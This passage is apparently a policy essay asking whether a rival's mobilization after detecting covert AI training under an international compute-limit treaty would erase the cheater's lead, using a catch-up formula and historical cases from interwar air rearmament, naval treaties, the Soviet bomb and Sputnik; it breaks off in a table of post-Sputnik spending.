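# Mobilization after exposure: whether a rival's response would cancel the gains of covert AI training

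## What exposure could cost a cheater, and how to measure it

When a state learns that a rival has secretly or suddenly pulled ahead, it sometimes spends, builds and recruits far faster than before. The best-known example is the American reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. In other cases the discovery changed very little. If states agreed to limit the training of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and one kept training in secret, a rival that found out might respond strongly enough to erase the cheater's lead.

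The case involves two states, most plausibly the United States and China. Both promise not to train AI systems above a certain size, but only one keeps the promise. The other runs a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to the agreement. It might build an undeclared data centre or secretly use chips in one already known to inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems for inspectors. Some months later, the compliant state finds out and becomes the responding state. It can complain, impose sanctions or threaten force. It can also abandon the limit itself and try to win the race that the cheater has started.

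### Why a cheater might fear the response more than the penalty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text, which gives some idea of the formal penalties a cheater could face. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. If doubts remain, an Executive Council can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the two leading states are the council's only initial members, and it takes its proactive decisions by consensus, so on a plain reading either could veto its own punishment.

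The draft also allows each party to act alone against a project that aims at superintelligence, using cyber sabotage, chip seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes. This threat would frighten any cheater that believed it. But if both parties are nuclear powers, a strike on a data centre risks a war, and the cheater may bet that its rival will not take that risk.

The responding state can start a faster AI programme of its own without a vote in the council or an attack on anybody. Such a programme also threatens the lead that the cheater wanted. The cheater gains by advancing while its rival stands still, and the rival's standstill may be worth as much as the cheater's own progress. A reader on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, objected to one treaty proposal on the grounds that China could sign, cheat and come out ahead simply because the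 deal had slowed American progress. Exposure puts that benefit at risk. Sanctions leave the cheater poorer but still ahead, whereas a rival moving at three times its speed may soon overtake it.

To race, the responding state would have to break the agreement. Withdrawing under the draft's terms would not help, since a party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

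No treaty text lists a rival's mobilization as a penalty for cheating, and a cheater may overlook it. It can deter only a cheater that foresees it. A state that expects only a complaint and some sanctions will go ahead, and its rival will then mobilize too late to deter the cheating, though the mobilization can still change who wins. A state might also make the opposite mistake and hold back for fear of a reaction that its rival would never have managed.

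### Training compute

A developer trains an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, in a training run. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of that, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

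The worry is about what a finished AI system can do, but the limit is on training operations, mainly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance, and large numbers of operations need large numbers of specialised chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects.

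Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at a realistic but optimistic level of efficiency, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would cross the forbidden line of 10²⁴ in about twelve days, and 10,000 would cross it in just over a day. Larger data centres are also easier to find. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become hard below 100.

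AI progress comes from better algorithms as well as more compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, so their draft restricts research as well as training. Because a covert project could gain ground through either algorithms or compute, a lead in AI is better measured in months of progress than in chips.

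### Restoration and surge, detection and exposure

Restoration is a response that only returns the responding state to where it would have been without the agreement. A surge goes further, to a pace the state would not otherwise have chosen. The distinction goes back to Ikle's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), an early study of what might deter a violator.

How much a cheater has to lose depends on which response it expects from its rival. If it expects restoration, exposure returns it to the open race it would have faced without an agreement. If it expects a surge, it may end up further behind than if it had complied. In a technological race, a rival that stopped for a year and then resumes its old pace falls short even of restoration, because it does not recover the lost year.

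Calling something a surge always requires a judgement about what the state would have done otherwise. If a government doubles a budget after a discovery but would have doubled it anyway, the discovery did not affect the budget. This judgement is hard to make for historical cases, where the earlier trend is often steep and the alternative unknowable, and it will be no easier for AI, where spending was already growing fast.

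Detection occurs when the responding government becomes convinced that the advance or violation is real. Exposure occurs when the public or the legislature learns of the detected advance. A government may keep what it knows secret for months, to protect a source or because it has no plan. Some responses can begin in secret, but a legislature will not vote large sums to counter a threat it doesn't know about.

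Evidence that convinces one government may not convince anyone else. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the Reagan administration's charge that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to build support for the charge, and many American allies concluded that they could not trust Washington's evidence. Evidence of hidden AI chips could be even harder to present. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing capacity into China through 2025. Such an uncertain estimate might alarm an intelligence agency without persuading a parliament.

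### The catch-up formula

Whether a surge cancels the cheater's gains depends on a few quantities:

- *L*, the head start: the cheater's lead at the moment of detection, in months of progress at a stated pace.
- *c*, the cheater's pace after detection.
- *r*, the responding state's pace before its response takes hold, and *v*, its pace afterwards.
- *d*, the response delay: the months from detection until the faster effort is under way. Time spent persuading a legislature falls inside it.

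The time from detection to overtaking, *t*, is then

t = (L + (v − r)d) / (v − c), provided that v exceeds c.

The formula adds the months of delay to the months it then takes to close the gap. During the delay the gap changes by c − r each month, so it stands at L + (c − r)d when the faster effort begins. From then on it shrinks by v − c each month. If v does not exceed c, a cheater that is still ahead when the response begins stays ahead.

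In one example, a cheater has a head start of 12 months at detection, and its pace is the unit of speed (c = 1). The responding state had stopped completely (r = 0), needs three months to restart (d = 3), and then works three times as fast as the cheater (v = 3). The gap grows from 12 months to 15 during the delay, then closes at two months per month, which takes 7.5 months. The responding state therefore catches up 10.5 months after detection.

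Whether that is soon enough depends on how close the cheater was to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals, so that catching up later is of no use. If the cheater needs 8 more months to get there, it wins. If it needs 18, the responding state overtakes it and, still working at triple pace, reaches the same level of capability about 13 months after detection, five months before the cheater would. Had the cheater kept the agreement, it would not have faced such a rival.

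The result is sensitive to both speed and delay. With the same head start, and with c = 1 and r = 0 as before, the months from detection to overtaking are:

| Pace after response (v) | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 15 | 24 |
| 5 | 6.75 | 10.5 | 18 |

No value of v can bring t below d, so a cheater that can reach its goal before its rival gets organised is safe from any surge. By the same formula, v must exceed (L + cT − rd) / (T − d) for the rival to overtake within T months. In the example, a responding state has to work at more than four times the cheater's pace if the cheater is 8 months from its goal, and more than twice its pace if the cheater is 18 months away.

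The terms of the agreement partly determine some of these numbers. A complete halt makes r zero. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, so r would stay above zero for much of the time.

The response delay and the later pace depend heavily on retained compute, the AI chips that a compliant state keeps under monitoring and could use for forbidden training if the agreement ended. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if states had dismantled their chips and chip factories. Plan A would also make some of the build-up reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that would let each side destroy the computing capacity the other had added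 since the deal, which would restrain both the cheater and the rival's surge.

The formula assumes that each pace stays constant once the response has begun, which is a strong assumption for AI. The cheater's pace could jump on exposure, because a state with nothing left to hide can use its declared chips for forbidden training too. In the example, a cheater that tripled its pace at that moment would never lose its lead. Its pace could also keep rising through an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The state that reaches it first pulls away, and a fixed c then understates its rival's disadvantage. Sabotage or a cut-off of chip supplies would slow the cheater.

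The time the cheater still needs is probably the least certain figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the Plan A forecasters' estimate of more than a decade for a project on hidden chips, but that estimate applies to a world in which their whole scheme is already working.

Past cases, from interwar rearmament to the nuclear test moratorium, can show how large the quantities were when governments discovered that a rival was ahead, but they cannot supply the values for AI. The same questions apply to each case: how large the head start was at detection, how long the response took to get under way, how much faster the state then moved than it would have anyway, and whether it overtook the leader while overtaking still mattered.

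## 1935–1950: the German air force, Japanese battleships and the atomic bomb

### The German air force

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to have an air force. Germany began building one in secret, and British officials watched it grow. By February 1934 they knew of 234 German aircraft of military types and another 65 under construction, according to an Air Ministry review (The National Archives, *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935*, 1935). That month the Secretary of State for Air told the Cabinet he was "gravely perturbed" that almost every other power was developing its air force faster than Britain. Yet he asked for only two new home squadrons, plus two to replace squadrons that existed only on paper, because disarmament talks were still going on and he did not want to prejudge them.

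Detection therefore came at least a year before exposure. The first expansion plan, Scheme A, followed in July 1934. It aimed for 1,252 first-line aircraft (those in operational squadrons, excluding reserves and trainers) at home by March 1939. Ministers hoped that the announcement alone would deter Germany, but Hitler responded by speeding up German rearmament. ibiblio's *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF), describes Scheme A as designed more to impress Germany than to prepare the RAF for early action, with almost no provision for reserves.

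Germany formally established its air force on 1 March 1935, and Hermann Göring told a British journalist about it on 10 March (RAF Museum, *British Military Aviation in 1935*). Later that month Hitler told Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. Simon reported the claim to the House of Commons on 3 April (Hansard 1935).

The claim was false. The official RAF history on ibiblio estimates that the secret German force had at most 584 operational aircraft in December 1934 and at most 1,000 by March 1935. The RAF had at least 3,000, counting reserves. In the catch-up formula, Germany's head start at exposure was therefore negative, but its pace was much faster, since its factories built nearly three times as many aircraft as Britain's in 1935.

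The Air Staff, the RAF's professional planners, correctly maintained that the RAF was still stronger, but the Cabinet believed Hitler instead. On 22 May Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister a few weeks later, told the Commons that he had been "completely wrong" about the future growth of the German force. He announced a larger programme, Scheme C, which raised the home target to 1,512 first-line aircraft by March 1937. The Air Staff had wanted two more years because it feared that hasty growth would ruin the quality of the service. Hitler may have meant his boast to intimidate the British, but it led them to expand the RAF sooner than an honest figure would have done.

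The British did not move very fast. Scheme C required about 3,800 aircraft in two years, when the Air Ministry had received only 620 in 1934, according to Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*. But the extra money voted in May 1935 was £1 million, according to Michael Postan's official history of British war production (*Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, on ibiblio). Postan dates the first real expansion to Scheme F, which the Cabinet approved in February 1936. It called for more than 8,000 aircraft over three years, with proper reserves and modern designs. It also introduced "shadow factories", which the government paid for and car manufacturers ran.

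Grimwood, in *Aftermath of Munich*, reproduces the historian Richard Overy's figures for total aircraft output:

| Year | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 368 | 633 |
| 1934 | 1,968 | 740 |
| 1935 | 3,183 | 1,140 |
| 1936 | 5,112 | 1,877 |
| 1937 | 5,606 | 2,153 |
| 1938 | 5,235 | 2,827 |
| 1939 | 8,295 | 7,940 |
| 1940 | 10,247 | 15,049 |

Other counts differ a little; Ritchie, for example, gives 893 British military deliveries for 1935 and 2,218 for 1937. On either count, British output roughly doubled in the two years after exposure, but the gap with Germany still widened because German output started higher and was also growing.

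### Why the British response took three years

Postan mainly blames tight budgets and the government's wish to protect ordinary business. Until March 1938 the services had to rearm without interfering with normal trade. The Treasury made a serious case for restraint, arguing that Britain could not hope to match an aggressor in a short war. Its chances depended on outlasting Germany in a long one, which would require sound finances. Annual spending on RAF equipment rose from £9.4 million in the year to March 1934 to £39.3 million three years later, but the Air Ministry thought this far too little.

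Ritchie disagrees, arguing that the main obstacle to production was technical. Aircraft makers were changing from wood-and-fabric biplanes to all-metal monoplanes, and they could not produce the new machines in quantity until they had settled the designs. They had too few draughtsmen, and the Air Ministry gave them 55 experimental projects at once. Parts that were needed together arrived at different times. At the end of March 1938, Supermarine, the maker of the Spitfire fighter, had 35 finished fuselages but only four sets of wings. Deliveries of most of the new types began six to nine months late.

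If Ritchie is right, a larger budget in 1935 would mostly have bought obsolete aircraft. France's experience offers some support. It placed hurried orders between 1933 and 1935, and by 1938, according to the official RAF history, its air force was full of aircraft unfit to fight the Germans. Ritchie also shows that counting aircraft understates British progress. The number delivered rose by 21 per cent in 1937, but their total structure weight rose by 74 per cent because the new aircraft were much larger.

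The two explanations are partly compatible. More money could not have sped up work on the Spitfire's wing much, but it could have paid for more factories and trained more technicians. Ritchie regrets that nobody set up a national training programme in 1935, which would have come too late for Scheme C but would have helped during the war.

Germany's annexation of Austria in March 1938 set off the surge. The Cabinet dropped the rule about normal trade, and on 27 April it approved Scheme L, for 12,000 aircraft in two years. ibiblio's text of Postan calls this the real turning point, because ministers now asked how many aircraft industry could build instead of how many the Treasury would pay for. Output still stayed at about 200 a month through the early summer because firms could not absorb new workers as quickly as they had promised. The Air Ministry brought in a railway engineer, Ernest Lemon,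 who proposed that the main firms hand at least 35 per cent of their outstanding orders to subcontractors. By the end of the year deliveries were ahead of the programme, and by the outbreak of war in September 1939 they had reached nearly 800 a month, equal to German output.

The response delay, counted from exposure in March 1935, was about three years, and Britain needed another year and a half to match Germany's monthly production. The earlier schemes had created the designs and much of the factory space on which the surge depended. Britain also caught up sooner because German output hardly changed between 1936 and 1938 instead of growing as it had before.

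Monthly output also overstates the progress of the side that is catching up, because it ignores everything the leader has already built. By the table's cumulative totals from 1934, Britain was still some 12,700 aircraft behind at the end of 1939. With Ritchie's figures for 1941 included (20,094 British and 11,776 German aircraft), Britain's total caught up with Germany's only at the end of that year. Cumulative totals probably understate Britain's progress, because a biplane built in 1934 had little military value in 1941.

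### What the delay cost Britain

At the Munich conference in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. According to Grimwood, the RAF then had one squadron of Spitfires, which was not yet fully equipped or trained, and five of Hurricanes, its other modern fighter, whose guns would not fire above 15,000 feet. A year later it had ten Spitfire squadrons and sixteen Hurricane squadrons. Neville Chamberlain, by then prime minister, told his Cabinet that on the flight home from Germany he had imagined a German bomber following the same course over London, and had felt that Britain was in no position to justify going to war.

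Britain's weakness in the air made its concession over Czechoslovakia easier to justify, but may not have decided it. Grimwood does not think slow rearmament caused Czechoslovakia to lose its independence. He believes Chamberlain detested war so much that he would have sought a settlement even with stronger defences. The Chiefs of Staff also told ministers that nothing could save the Czechoslovak army from a decisive defeat, a judgement Grimwood considers unfounded.

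When war came, the German air force had 3,609 first-line aircraft and the RAF had 1,911, including those overseas. In 1940 Britain built almost 50% more aircraft than Germany, and it had fighters of comparable quality in time for the German air offensive that summer. The British response came soon enough to help save Britain, but too late to help Czechoslovakia or Poland, and the RAF was still the smaller air force when it fought in France in May 1940. A cheater that wants a quick gain against a third country has less to fear from a rival's slow surge than one that needs a lasting lead.

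### Japanese battleships and the escalator clause

British ministers had to devise their response in 1935. In 1938, when Japan would not disclose the size of its new battleships, Britain, France and the United States already had a response written into a treaty.

Agreements of 1922 and 1930 had limited the navies of the leading powers. In 1934 Japan announced that it would not extend them beyond 1936. It then withdrew from the London conference on their replacement, after Britain and the United States refused it equality in warship tonnage. On 25 March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty limiting battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan never joined, so it did not break the treaty. An encyclopedia article, *London Naval Treaties*, describes the agreement as powerless without Japan, Germany and Italy.

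The drafters had foreseen part of the problem. Article 25, the escalator clause, allowed a party to exceed the limits if a state outside the treaty built ships that did so. The party had to notify the others and consult them on how far it would exceed the limits. It could do this without withdrawing from the treaty, and the remaining limits stayed in force.

In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was not building above 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to give one. Britain then invoked the clause, citing reports of oversized Japanese ships and Japan's refusal, according to a newspaper summary of its note (*Navy Strength*, Papers Past). The American government conceded in a telegram of 8 March that it had no completely convincing evidence for these reports, but it still wanted to invoke the clause and set no new upper limit (US State Department, *The Secretary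 of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938).

After three months of consultations, the three parties signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons the same day (Hansard (1938)). The new ceiling came less than five months after Japan's refusal. Italy joined the protocol in December.

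But the raised limit only allowed the three navies to build larger ships, which took years. The United States ordered its first 45,000-ton battleships, the Iowa class, in 1939, and the first entered service in February 1943. By then Japan's *Yamato* had been at sea for more than a year. She carried 18-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons, far more than even the raised limit allowed. The other powers had raised the limit in response to her, but Japan had kept her size secret well enough that they had to guess at it.

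The protocol was a partial restoration, not a surge. It gave the three governments back some of the freedom they would have had without a treaty, but it obliged nobody to build anything. In July 1940 Congress authorised an increase of about 70 per cent in the size of the American fleet, but the secret tonnage of Japan's battleships had little to do with that decision. France had fallen a month earlier, and it seemed possible that Germany would control the Atlantic coast of Europe and that Britain might be next. Japan's wider ambitions also mattered.

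The escalator clause shortened the response delay because the parties had agreed in advance on what would count as a trigger and how each could respond. They could act on a suspicion and a refusal to answer. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, makes a state that withdraws wait twelve months. But a government that wants to build more anyway can use a suspicion as an excuse to invoke an escalator clause, and a higher limit spreads beyond the states that asked for it. Britain had matching naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and had to notify them, so a step directed at Japan also loosened the restraints in Europe.

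### The Soviet bomb

The atomic bomb set off two responses, a Soviet one to Hiroshima in 1945 and an American one to the first Soviet test in 1949. No agreement limited atomic weapons, so neither government had broken one. The two episodes can show how fast a state moves when it discovers that a rival has the most powerful weapon in existence, or has built it years earlier than expected.

Soviet leaders knew about the American project from their spies well before Hiroshima. They had set up a laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1943, but gave it modest resources because they were fighting a war. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 made the project a priority. Two weeks later, on 20 August, Stalin created a special committee to build a bomb and put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge. Beria could demand materials and labour, including prisoners, from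 the rest of a ruined economy. Stalin did not need a legislature's approval, and a small team of scientists was already in place.

The Soviet Union took four years to build the bomb. It started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The United States had reached the same milestones in December 1942 and July 1945. Going from reactor to bomb took the Americans a little over 31 months and the Soviets 32. With every priority the state could give it, the Soviet programme moved from reactor to bomb at about the American wartime pace, but reached each milestone about four years later.

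The Soviets also knew much of what they needed in advance. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Lobner notes that the device they tested in 1949 may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. German scientists whom the Soviets took east after the war also contributed. The National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019) adds to the evidence on their role.

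Espionage spared the Soviet designers mistakes and gave them confidence that the design would work, but it could not supply uranium or plutonium. Soviet engineers spent most of the four years looking for uranium and building reactors to make plutonium. One or two years saved seems a reasonable estimate, though no one can test it. A follower can copy knowledge faster than it can build plants, so a leader's secrets are worth more to a follower held back by missing knowledge than to one held back by missing plants.

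American analysts underestimated how quickly the Soviets would build an atomic bomb. In 1948 and 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as a possible one, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviets tested a bomb about ten months before the earlier date and nearly four years before the later one. The CIA was wrong partly because of strict Soviet secrecy and partly because the office responsible was so occupied with Soviet intentions in general that nuclear work became a minor part of its effort.

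### How the United States found out

The American government had misjudged the date of the test, but it had prepared to detect it. In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the director of central intelligence, wrote to General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, about coordinating the detection of foreign atomic work. Declassified documents at the National Security Archive trace how this effort led to a detection organisation that was running by mid-1949, before most analysts thought there would be anything to detect. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for it because he feared an atomic Pearl Harbor. The system relied on aircraft that collected radioactive dust, and the planned network of seismic and acoustic sensors was not yet in place.

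On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet explosion, a specially equipped American aircraft picked up radioactivity off the coast of Siberia. On 9 September the head of the CIA reported abnormal radioactive contamination over the North Pacific to President Truman, in a document that Foreign Policy describes as the president's first sign of the Soviet success. Laboratory analysis of the debris then confirmed the cause, and on 23 September Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union.

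The American government made the Soviet test public 25 days after it took place. History News Network suggests that the White House wanted to get ahead of a triumphant Soviet announcement, though apparently none had been planned. Wikiwand's *Joe 1* reports that Soviet leaders had hoped to keep the test secret to avoid encouraging the United States to expand its own atomic programme, and did not know that the Americans could detect it. This is a weak source for a claim about what Stalin wanted, but if it is right, Soviet leaders had considered the risk of an American surge and thought secrecy would prevent it.

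### The hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

Truman's government responded in two ways, and the first was to build more and larger nuclear weapons. In October 1949 Truman approved an expansion of the plants that made bomb material, but his officials had begun studying it before the Soviet test, so it might well have gone ahead anyway. The test had more influence on the decision about the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. According to Wikiwand, Truman learned of the possibility thirteen days after announcing the Soviet test. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme, but on 31 January 1950, a little over four months after the Soviet test became public, Truman overruled them and ordered the work to continue.

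The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1953. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians, who wrote that the Soviet test came "a scant nine months" later. The Soviet device was a different and much less powerful design, and the Soviets did not test a bomb of the American two-stage type until November 1955. The American lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which weapons are compared. The Soviet work was not a response to Truman's decision, since Soviet physicists had been developing their design since 1948.

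Truman's second response was a review of American strategy, which he ordered on the same day as the hydrogen bomb. In April 1950, officials from the State and Defense Departments delivered the resulting secret paper, NSC 68, to the National Security Council. NSC 68 predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and called for a rapid build-up of American conventional and nuclear forces before then. It included no cost estimate, but its supporters privately had in mind $40 billion a year or more, about three times the existing defence budget.

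EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR* says that the Soviet test led to the review, which led to massively increased military spending. The budget figures show a long pause between the test and the increase. Spending on national defence was about $13.2 billion in fiscal 1949 and $13.7 billion in fiscal 1950, which ran from July 1949 to June 1950 and included the Soviet test, the hydrogen bomb decision and NSC 68. Spending lags behind decisions, so the next year's budget is better evidence of the response. In January 1950, four months after the announcement, Truman asked Congress for about $13.5 billion for the armed forces. When he received NSC 68, he sent it back for cost estimates instead of approving it, and in early May he was still telling reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller.

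North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Truman sent American troops within a week and began asking Congress for more money in July. He approved the conclusions of NSC 68 at the end of September. Congress eventually provided about $48 billion for defence for fiscal 1951, an increase of nearly $35 billion, almost all of which came after the invasion. Actual spending rose to $23.6 billion in fiscal 1951, $46.1 billion in 1952 and $52.8 billion in 1953.

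Much of this money went to the build-up that NSC 68 had recommended, including aircraft, more atomic weapons and extra divisions for Europe, rather than to the war. The Soviet test may therefore partly explain how the money was spent, because it had led officials to prepare a plan that was ready when Congress became willing to pay, but it does not explain why Congress became willing. Similarly, British ministers had expansion schemes on paper for nearly four years before the annexation of Austria removed the limits on spending. In both countries, news of a rival's new weapons led to much planning, but the large sums followed only when that rival, or one of its allies, used force against another country.

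The Soviet test may have indirectly caused some of the spending that followed the invasion, by making Stalin bolder. In early 1950 he gave Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, permission to invade, after refusing him before. Lobner describes a secret CIA estimate, completed that April, of how far Soviet possession of the bomb had changed the likelihood of direct Soviet military action. But Stalin's situation had changed in other ways too. The communists had won the civil war in China, and American troops had left South Korea in 1949. With so many possible causes, the $35 billion cannot measure what the United States would have spent in response to the Soviet bomb alone. Before the invasion, the American response appears to have been a decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with little change in the defence budget.

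## 1957–1961: what the United States funded after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It was a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter. The launch broke no agreement, and both superpowers had promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific cooperation that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. But most Americans had assumed their country would be first. They also worried that a rocket able to lift Sputnik could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

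After the first Soviet atomic bomb, the American defence budget barely changed until North Korea invaded the South. No invasion followed Sputnik, but within a year Congress had created a space agency, passed an education act and more than doubled the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for research and science teaching. The new spending was far smaller than in 1950, and the defence budget again rose only a little.

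### From Sputnik to Explorer

According to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), the American administration knew of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite in orbit by the end of 1957. It did not speed up its own project, Vanguard, in response. The Naval Research Laboratory was building a new rocket for Vanguard, partly to avoid disturbing the Army's and Air Force's missile work and partly so that scientists everywhere could share the data. That rocket would not be ready before 1958.

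In September 1956 an Army Jupiter-C rocket climbed to 682 miles, high enough to launch a satellite, but the Army's chief rocket engineer, Wernher von Braun, was under orders not to put one in the nose cone. When President Eisenhower asked about this four days after Sputnik, the deputy secretary of defense told him that the Army could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 study of his presidency.

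At first Eisenhower changed nothing. On 9 October he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", though he admitted he wished American missile work were further ahead. The next day he asked his National Security Council to firmly support the existing satellite programme.

Sputnik 2 followed on 3 November. It weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog, and its rocket was powerful enough to send a missile 5,000 miles. In an address to the country on 7 November, Eisenhower appointed James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as presidential science adviser and announced a single director for all missile work. He rejected demands for a massive increase in defence spending.

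On the same day, the National Security Council discussed a secret report from the Gaither committee. Eisenhower had appointed the committee in April, six months before Sputnik, to assess a $40 billion proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. Its members went well beyond that task, warning that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the American bomber force. They asked for an extra $3–5 billion a year for five years, mainly to protect the bombers and buy more missiles. Shelters would cost more. The report soon leaked, and the Washington Post published a summary in December.

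Eisenhower had promised an American satellite for December 1957. On 6 December, Vanguard exploded on its launch pad in front of the press. The Army put Explorer 1 into orbit with a Jupiter-C on the night of 31 January 1958, just under four months after Sputnik. The delay was short because the rocket already existed and the government only had to let the Army use it. A state that had complied with an AI agreement but kept plenty of compute might be in a similar position if the agreement collapsed.

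### The new agencies and the education act

The first new organisation was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), set up inside the Defense Department. In February 1958 several senators proposed handing space to the Atomic Energy Commission or to a new science department. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, responded by placing all military space work under ARPA, so that the Army, Navy and Air Force would stop competing over it. That work included a reconnaissance satellite the Air Force had begun before Sputnik. ARPA could start within about four months of Sputnik because it was part of an existing department and took over projects the services were already paying for. Its creation is therefore weak evidence of how much new money went into space. A US Air Force history nevertheless traces both ARPA and the civilian space agency to the shock of Sputnik.

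Eisenhower did not want a civilian agency at first. He thought the main use of space for some years would be military, and told Republican leaders, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" Killian and his fellow advisers changed his mind. They proposed turning the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had studied flight since 1915, into the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Eisenhower sent the plan to Congress on 2 April, both houses passed bills in June, and he signed the law on 29 July.

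NASA opened on 1 October 1958, a year after Sputnik, with NACA's staff and laboratories. Its budget took longer to grow. The federal table *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development* lists $115 million for NASA's research and development in its first fiscal year and $330 million in its second, which began in July 1959, 21 months after Sputnik's launch.

The National Defense Education Act came last. Eisenhower had spent two years trying to get federal money for school buildings, but amendments on racial desegregation had complicated his bills. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that the two of them had decided before Sputnik to switch to mathematics and science teaching. Folsom presented the plan to the Cabinet after the launch, when it was much easier to win support for it.

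On 27 January 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress for a four-year programme costing $1.6 billion, which included ten thousand university scholarships a year and some money for the NSF. The House of Representatives replaced the scholarships with low-interest loans, which suited Eisenhower, who had been uncomfortable with the scholarships. He signed the act on 2 September, eleven months after Sputnik.

The final National Defense Education Act provided about $1 billion, according to *NSF and Postwar US Science* (Blevins, 2025). *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Peterson, 2019) lists what it paid for: student loans, school laboratory equipment, foreign language teaching, fellowships for future university teachers, and school counsellors who would test pupils and identify the gifted ones. Another $60 million went to vocational training. Anyone who took the money had to sign an affidavit of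 loyalty to the United States.

Eisenhower signed the act just as the academic year was beginning, so little of the money can have reached students before 1959. Even a student who began a four-year physics degree with one of the first loans would not have graduated until about 1963.

The NSF received its extra money sooner, when its larger budget took effect in July 1958, nine months after Sputnik. It had been running courses for science teachers since 1954, so it could spend more by expanding programmes that already worked. The White House used some of these programmes as models for the education act.

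### How much spending rose

The American fiscal year then ran from 1 July to 30 June. Fiscal 1958 began three months before Sputnik's launch, and fiscal 1959 was the first year whose entire budget Congress wrote after it. The table gives millions of dollars at the prices of the time, with fiscal 2023 dollars in brackets.

| Fiscal year | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
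| NSF appropriations | 40 (335) | 52 (421) | 138 (1,101) | 153 (1,207) | 176 (1,369) |
| Federal research and development, obligations | 3,932 (33,000) | 4,570 (37,000) | 6,694 (54,000) | 7,552 (60,000) | 9,059 (71,000) |
| NASA research and development, outlays (NACA before 1959) | 55 (460) | 72 (580) | 115 (920) | 330 (2,600) | 646 (5,000) |
| Student loans under the education act, amounts authorized | – | – | 47.5 (380) | 75 (590) | 82.5 (640) |
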